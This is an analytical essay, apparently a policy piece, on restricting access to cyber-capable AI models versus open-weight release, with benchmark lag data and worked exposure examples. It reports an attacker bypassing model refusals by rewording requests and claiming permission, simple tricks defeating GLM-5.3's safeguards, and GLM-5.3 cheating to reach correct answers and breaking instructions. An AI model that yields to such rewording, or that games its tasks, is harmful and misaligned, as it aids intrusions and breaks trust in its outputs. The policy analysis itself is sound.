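Saxe's example is GLM-5.2, which he considers the first open-weight model widely accepted as able to work on long tasks without supervision. He estimates that an attacker could run it privately on eight high-end AI chips. He expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords and exploits. Buyers would face no refusals, and no developer would read their requests.

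An open-weight model is therefore much more like Mimikatz than like Mythos. The developer's last real decision is whether to publish. A staged release like the one Farmer and Venema planned for SATAN is still possible, but it ends as soon as one early recipient leaks the files. The main remaining difference from Mimikatz is the cost of the hardware. Mimikatz runs on an ordinary laptop, while a leading open-weight model needs machines that an attacker has to buy, rent or steal.

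Rescorla concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. At best, he writes, controls on hosted models force attackers to use open-weight models, supply their own computers and accept slightly weaker results. He would put the effort into repairing critical systems and widely used open-source software. This is good advice, but the controls are still useful because forcing attackers to use weaker, more expensive models gives defenders a head start. The length of that head start depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones.

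Saxe wants the strongest hosted models to reach defenders everywhere, even if attackers sometimes get access too. He also points out that the developer's staff watch the model around the clock. This monitoring is probably a better argument for wide access than the history of Metasploit, but it is a control that Metasploit's publishers never had.

### What the controls cost defenders

Restricted access has not prevented large-scale defensive work. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July. The total comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true figure to be at least five times higher. Nobody outside the program can check these figures, and the count does not show how many flaws the partners fixed. The drawbacks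 of restricted access fall mainly on people outside such programs.

Refusals interfere with legitimate work. Before the June suspension, an Anthropic manager told Axios that the company had deliberately made Fable 5's filters conservative, so they would also catch some honest security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). The filter that ended the suspension made this worse by sending some ordinary coding and debugging requests to the weaker model. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes running into Anthropic's new restrictions in April, when he thought AI agents were greatly speeding up the work of red teams, which test an organization by attacking it. Anthropic acknowledges in its terms that even approved users still get blocked.

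Access restrictions affect individual researchers more than companies. A self-employed tester can download Metasploit in minutes but cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, and a small firm without a recognized accreditation needs at least two certified testers. OpenAI accepts individuals at both levels, so Anthropic could reverse this exclusion. Students and hobbyists, whom Saxe wants to see experimenting, may struggle to get access at all. Help Net Security describes Defense Access as open to individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws, which beginners lack and Kali Linux has never required.

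O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting protects companies that can afford compliance contracts, while the volunteer-run open-source projects they depend on have no such budgets. The objection has some force, although Anthropic accepts maintainers into Defense Access and has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so access to a stronger model would not help them much unless it saved them time on repairs.

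Monitoring also creates risks for defenders. Anthropic normally keeps a record of what program members do, because it could not otherwise detect misuse, but these records could include sensitive information such as a bank's list of unpatched flaws. Some organizations are exempt from data retention, and Anthropic plans to let others store the records on cloud systems they control. Each exemption protects a customer's secrets but gives Anthropic less to examine if that customer, or someone using its account, turns out to be an attacker.

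Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) supports open models partly by arguing that organizations with sensitive data should generally not send it to an outside AI provider. With an open model, it argues, they can keep everything on their own machines, train the model on their own records and inspect what it did. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has a stake in the question, but the concern is practical for a hospital or a defense ministry. Addressing it does not require anyone to publish the strongest models, since a hospital could use an existing open model for its sensitive data and a hosted one for everything else.

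Hugging Face also argues that much of Mythos's success came from the system around the model, and that smaller models in well-designed systems might achieve similar results. If so, controls on the best models would matter less, because attackers could build such systems around smaller models. But in Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview wrote far more working exploits than Opus 4.6, which suggests that the model still matters a great deal.

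### Who gets to choose

Farmer and Venema planned to give SATAN to chosen sites about six weeks before releasing it to everyone. For six months, Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, and then it opened a regular application process. Axios reported that by June, organizations had spent two months lobbying the company for access.

The Stimson Center objects that restricted access concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies. Foreign customers learned in June that Washington could cut them off without warning, and the think tank expects some to turn to Chinese models. It also argues that restriction diverts money and attention from patching, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. It concedes temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

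The worry about power is well founded. A company that sells security products now decides which other security companies get its best model, and for the highest level it decides together with a government. The claim about money is weaker, because vetting applicants costs the government little and nothing suggests that vetting caused the proposed cut. A government could both vet applicants and pay for patching. An independent body could also choose who gets access, and Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might eventually be the best home for large projects of this kind.

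### Whether restriction mostly binds the honest

The old argument for releasing tools ended with the claim that secrecy mostly restricts honest people, because criminals can buy the same tools on black markets. Vetted access does burden honest people, who hand over their passports, wait for a decision and are sometimes refused.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers apply for access to a model, and the developer's checks reject 10% of the defenders and 90% of the attackers. The model is then available to 90% of the defenders who applied but only 10% of the attackers. Publishing it as a tool would have made it available to both groups, and keeping it secret would have made it available to neither. The checks still reject 990 defenders and 90 attackers, or 11 defenders for every attacker, so the old argument that restrictions keep out more defenders than attackers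 is right by that count.

A developer can also correct mistakes in granting or refusing access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and it can remove a criminal who got in. The black market still exists, but it can only sell access to accounts that the developer may close the next day. Tool publishers had to make one decision for everybody and could not reverse it.

All of this holds only if attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. If they could download one, the 90 rejected criminals would lose almost nothing while the 990 rejected defenders still waited for access, so the restriction would again mostly hinder honest users.

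## Whether attackers already have the capability

The value of vetting depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Evaluating the claim that they already have the capability requires knowing which attackers have it, exactly what they have, and when they got it. These questions were easy to answer for a Metasploit exploit based on a published advisory, but answering each one for a model requires evidence.

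### Which attackers

James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, divides attackers into three classes:

- Leading cyber powers, such as Russia, China, the US, the UK and Israel. Lewis thinks they have had abilities like those of Mythos for some time, though at greater cost.
- Advanced criminal groups, mainly Russian-speaking, that live off ransomware. He thinks they can probably duplicate some of what the leading powers do.
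- Everyone else, meaning states without hacking units and criminals without much money or skill. He expects them to gain most from tools like Mythos.

Lewis gives no evidence for what the leading powers have, and their secrecy would make it hard to find any. If he is right, the claim that attackers already have the capability is true of the first class, half true of the second and false of the third.

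Shevlane and Dafoe's warning against looking only at the most capable wrongdoers applies here, because most people in the Goldilocks zone belong to the third class.

Lewis replies, in effect, that the third class matters less because the first two already succeed so often. That may be true of current losses, but it can mislead about how much harm a new model would add. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first two classes cause $9 billion of harm a year and everyone else causes $1 billion. If a new model lets everyone else do five times as much damage, total harm rises by 40%, to $14 billion, even if the first two classes gain nothing.

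The third class already had some capability before Mythos, however. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses a low-skilled attacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude and Codex. He even edited his résumé on the server he attacked from. In more than 1,000 sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he got what he wanted by rewording the request less aggressively and stressing that he had permission. Unskilled attackers could therefore already use hosted models with ordinary safeguards to break into companies.

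Some criminals also had their own models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, which appeared on criminal forums in early 2025 and was built for attacks and designed to run on private machines. The paper does not report how well it worked.

### What exactly they have

Attackers might have an equally capable model, a weaker one, or only knowledge of a particular flaw. People who cite a test by the security company AISLE sometimes treat having a weaker model or knowing about a flaw as if it were the same as having an equally capable model.

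*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test by Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder. He gave small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, where a function copies up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with room for fewer than 100. All eight models recognized it. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, a tiny fraction of a leading model's.

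The models' results differed on the harder OpenBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole chain of errors and proposed essentially the real patch. Qwen3 32B had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly but labeled the OpenBSD code robust.

After Fort published, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's repaired function. Fort then gave the original and repaired code to most of the models three times each. Every model found the flaw in the original code every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b correctly called the repaired code safe every time. Three of the others called it flawed in all three runs. A model that called everything flawed would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test.

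This matters because Fort had already found the relevant function, and he gave it to the models with some explanation of where its input came from. Someone looking for an unknown flaw starts with the whole program. If a model wrongly flagged half of the 20,000 sound functions in a hypothetical program, its user would have to find one real flaw among about 10,000 false alarms. Fort says his results are an upper bound on what these models could do in a fully automatic search.

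*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, tested five models, two of them open, on the same two flaws with less help. Each model made eight attempts at finding the flaw in an entire file. On OpenBSD, the best result was a single attempt in which the open model Qwen 3.6-plus named the right function as the main problem and partly explained why. Most of the models did far better when given only the function. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then identified the flaw in all eight attempts, and Qwen 3.6-plus identified it in six.

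Neither test settles what an attacker could do with a small model. Semgrep used a simple prompt, whereas Mythos Preview ran as an agent that could test its guesses, and a model that succeeds one time in fifty would usually fail all eight attempts. Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. AISLE's own system uses a range of models and has found more than 180 flaws with public identifiers in over 30 projects. Fort adds in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that a University of California, Berkeley project ranks AISLE first in three of its eight categories of AI flaw-finding. AISLE benefits if customers believe that the system matters most, but the public identifiers are good evidence that its system finds real flaws.

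The post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* argues that people cited the small-model test as evidence for much more than it had shown. Fort answered in the comments that his critics were confusing this test with AISLE's record on live software. That record shows that a skilled team could find serious unknown flaws without Mythos after a year of engineering. This supports Lewis's guess about the leading powers, and perhaps about the best criminal groups. It provides little evidence about the third class and none about small open models, because AISLE also used large closed ones.

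The small-model test does resemble one kind of real attack, in which a published patch shows the attacker where to look. In April 2026, attackers could therefore already get cheap help in understanding flaws that somebody else had found. Turning that understanding into an attack was harder. The FreeBSD exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes of attack code, but the flaw let through only about 300 at a time. Mythos Preview split the code across 15 messages. None of the small models suggested this, though several proposed other, untested ways around the limit.

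### How far open-weight models trail

Attackers can also wait for an open-weight model that does what the restricted one does. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures how long that wait has been. It compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 (released by Z.ai in June) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks.

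The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made its own comparison in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to assess where GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, stands.

| Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
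| Releases from January to September 2025 | Various | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3, Epoch's index | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

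AISI considers its results on simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the overall gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, so the gap in hacking is not unusual.

These lags measure how long ago the best closed models were as capable as open models are now. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how long open models will take to match it, and the two periods are equal only if progress is steady. Progress wasn't steady in 2026, when AISI saw one of the largest jumps since it began testing with the appearance of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI cautioned that its four-to-seven-month lag did not predict when open models would make the same jump.

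In July, attackers did not yet have the capability. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing on Chrome's JavaScript engine, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 but produced no full exploit for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models produced full exploits for 20 of them on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

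Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten. An attacker could make up that difference by retrying if nobody were defending the network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3 for download.

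Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in the company's suite of multi-stage attacks. No publicly tested model had solved one by the end of 2025. But Kimi K3 solved nothing in a harder suite that requires finding new flaws in real software.

Anthropic says that open models caught up with Mythos Preview in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, and that simple tricks got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think open models are dangerous, but other groups' findings give its claims some support. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer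 of anyone who visited it with Firefox. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks, although it broke its instructions in separate tests.

Barry's figure is less alarming. CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.3 by September 17, so if Barry counted back from the model's release, by his figure GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from no later than March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 may therefore match Mythos Preview at some tasks but fall short overall, much as Kimi K3 did a few months earlier.

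Closed models have also improved. AISI reported that by December, two of OpenAI's models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder network than The Last Ones. The gap between open and closed models can look small on easier tests. the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that in tests by the company Vals, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of tasks on two simulated company networks, against 81% for OpenAI's most advanced hacking model. The models were carrying out multi-step instructions, so the tests may measure the ability to follow a plan of attack more than the ability to devise one.

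### The case that restriction came too late

Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, argued in June that ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models. The US government's order against Anthropic's models was in force at the time. He thought the attacker who broke into 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could have done the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. He also argued that refusals can't solve the problem, because legitimate testers and criminals make the same requests with different intentions. He concluded that governments should focus on securing systems, since keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

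Uren conceded that attackers could not yet simply tell an open-weight model to run a whole campaign. Ten weeks later, the PaperCut attacker ran hundreds of agents on a DeepSeek model. Uren's concession is now outdated, which strengthens his argument.

Saxe saw little sense in shutting down Mythos to keep zero-days from attackers, because defenders had been fixing the flaws found with leading models far faster than attackers had exploited new zero-days. He saw private, unlogged use of GLM-5.2 as the real emergency.

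Saxe also passed on reports that GLM-5.2 was as good as, or nearly as good as, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. But in CAISI's tests of exploit writing, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, while GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Saxe's argument, however, is mostly about the routine coding and command-line work that makes up most of an intrusion, and GLM-5.2 may have been good enough for that. It matched Opus 4.6, one of the two models that had solved RAND's challenges as agents, in CAISI's tests and on AISI's short tasks.

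By June 2026, the claim that attackers already had the capability was largely true for routine intrusions, where they rely on stolen passwords, public tools and known flaws, but false for the exploit writing that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

### The hardware and skill needed

In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in the week of the April announcement, Nathan Lambert says that an attacker who downloads a model also needs software that gives it tools and keeps it working on a task, and enough computing power to run it. He guessed, with wide uncertainty, that a model the size of Mythos would need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. On that basis he expected it to make the best attackers better without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

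Lambert thus expects the strongest attackers to gain most, while Lewis expects the weakest to. Later evidence favors Lewis, because both obstacles turned out to be lower than Lambert expected. Saxe estimated that eight H200 chips would run GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 is much larger, but at one byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 20 H200s, a fifth of the number Lambert gave. An attacker who doesn't mind leaving records can pay a hosting company instead of obtaining the chips. At the developers' advertised prices, one long AISI network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

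The PaperCut attacker used Codex, which OpenAI offers to programmers. One skilled person can also run a model for many customers, and Saxe expects a market of this kind.

Hardware requirements still hold back some attackers for a time. Few teenage hackers have 20 H200s, and anyone selling them access to a model for crime would be an obvious target for the police. The requirements offer the least protection against organized groups, who can afford the machines and share the cost.

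### Whether GLM-5.3's release proved the fears wrong

Lambert had written that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold Mythos Preview had set, that there was little public evidence of change more than a month later, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. After "Black October", a run of critical flaws in widely used software such as PHP and GitLab, Lambert (2026) revisited this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by it but says he is nervous about doing so. He still expects faster growth in existing trouble, not a sudden collapse, though he concedes that "fine" understates the trouble for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period.

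Lambert's inference from September to April has a gap, because by the time GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos for five months to find and repair flaws in their software. A calm September may mean that the restriction worked. In Lambert's favor, open-source maintainers had patched only a small part of what Anthropic reported, so if unpatched flaws were enough to cause a disaster, attackers using GLM-5.3 still had many to exploit. But criminals need time to adopt a new model, and one month is a short test. The autumn's events can't settle which explanation is right, because nobody can observe what would have happened if everyone had had Mythos in April.

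### How much a release adds

The careful version of "attackers already have it" is the marginal-risk test, which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied to open models in 2024. It asks how much risk a release adds to the risk from everything already available, after allowing for existing defenses. Applying the test requires stating that baseline and measuring the difference, so showing that a model can do harm, or that attackers already have some capability, is not enough to decide the result.

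Whether attackers already have a model's capabilities depends on the date, and the answer can change within months. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in July 2026, the baseline would have been GLM-5.2 and, by the end of the month, Kimi K3. Attackers would have gained a model that wrote full exploits for about half of the flaws in ExploitBench, while the best open model wrote none. By October the baseline would have included GLM-5.3, and by Anthropic's account of that model, publishing Mythos Preview would have added much less.

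The test can miss a large cumulative gain when developers apply it one release at a time. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the same evaluation, so Kimi K3 added only eight points. Three more gains of that size would bring open models roughly to Mythos Preview's score, yet each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. Comparing each release with a fixed earlier baseline, as well as with the release before it, would show the total gain.

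### Already and soon

If attackers already have an equal model, restricting access only hurts defenders, but if attackers will have one in five months, restricting access gives defenders that time to repair things first. Uren's evidence is about what attackers could do with the open models available in June, but his advice is for a world where everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, which had not happened yet.

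An invented example shows how much a head start can help defenders. A model can find 1,000 flaws in some software, and maintainers using it fix 150 a month. Exposure, in flaw-months, is the number of flaws open at the start of each month, added up over the months when attackers have the model. If everyone has the model from the beginning, exposure is 1,000 + 850 + 700 + 550 + 400 + 250 + 100, or 3,850 flaw-months. If defenders have it alone for the first five months, exposure is 250 + 100, or 350 flaw-months.

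| | 150 fixes a month | 30 fixes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure if attackers have the model from the start | 3,850 | 17,170 |
| Exposure after a five-month head start | 350 | 12,470 |
| Flaws still open when the head start ends | 250 | 850 |

With quick repairs, the head start removes 91% of the exposure. At 30 fixes a month it removes 27%, and attackers then get a model that can find the 850 flaws still open. Both extremes occur in practice, as Mozilla's single release and the backlog in open-source projects show. The head start still prevents more total exposure when repairs are slow, 4,700 flaw-months against 3,500, because more flaws would have been open during those five months. Slow patching is therefore a strong reason to fund patching rather than give attackers the model sooner.

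The length of the head start matters about as much as the speed of repair. At 150 fixes a month, a four-month head start, the low end of AISI's range, would leave 750 flaw-months of exposure, while a seven-month head start, the high end, would leave none.

If attackers already have a weaker model, the head start helps less but still helps. Suppose they could already find 30% of the 1,000 flaws with open models, and maintainers fixed flaws in no particular order. Exposure during the head start would be 30% of 3,500 flaw-months, or 1,050. The total would rise from 350 to 1,400 flaw-months, still well below 3,850.

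Defenders can also get a new head start with each generation of models. Attackers who are always five months behind would still become more capable each year, but they would be searching software that defenders had already searched with the same kind of model. Defenders lose this head start if a developer publishes its best model immediately or if a model leaks.

### "Others will release it anyway"

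In 2019, the two Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 were already arguing that someone else would publish an equivalent. Shevlane and Dafoe think developers should leave this argument out of the decision and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

If three companies have equally dangerous models, each can argue that its own release would change nothing because the other two will release theirs. If all three act on this reasoning, they make their own predictions come true and give attackers a capability that they would have lacked if all three had held back.

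A developer that cannot stop its rivals from releasing models has a serious argument against withholding its own. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3 anyway. A rule for the whole field does nothing if some developers ignore it. Customers of the developers who follow it lose the privacy of running a model on their own machines, and developers elsewhere gain influence. Lambert similarly argues that if the US banned open models, another country would build the best ones and become the center of the technology.

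Whether the reply "others will release it anyway" succeeds depends on the developer's position. The leader does not need rivals to agree to hold back, because none of them can yet publish an equivalent. Anthropic's restriction kept Mythos Preview's level of exploit writing out of open circulation for about five months, whatever Z.ai intended to do. The reply was true in April, but it only meant that the restriction's protection would be temporary. It is much stronger for a company that finishes a similar model in November, after GLM-5.3 is available to everyone, because holding back would protect few people.

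Shevlane and Dafoe's rule would exclude even this second case, because they also set aside the argument that a publication adds little to what others have already published. The marginal-risk test is the better guide here. No decision by a new developer can withdraw GLM-5.3, so ignoring it would deprive defenders of a useful model and gain nothing. Predictions about rivals deserve more suspicion, because a developer who wants to publish can always predict that somebody else is about to. The developer should at least have to name the rival and the expected month of release, and explain why defenders do not need the time before then.
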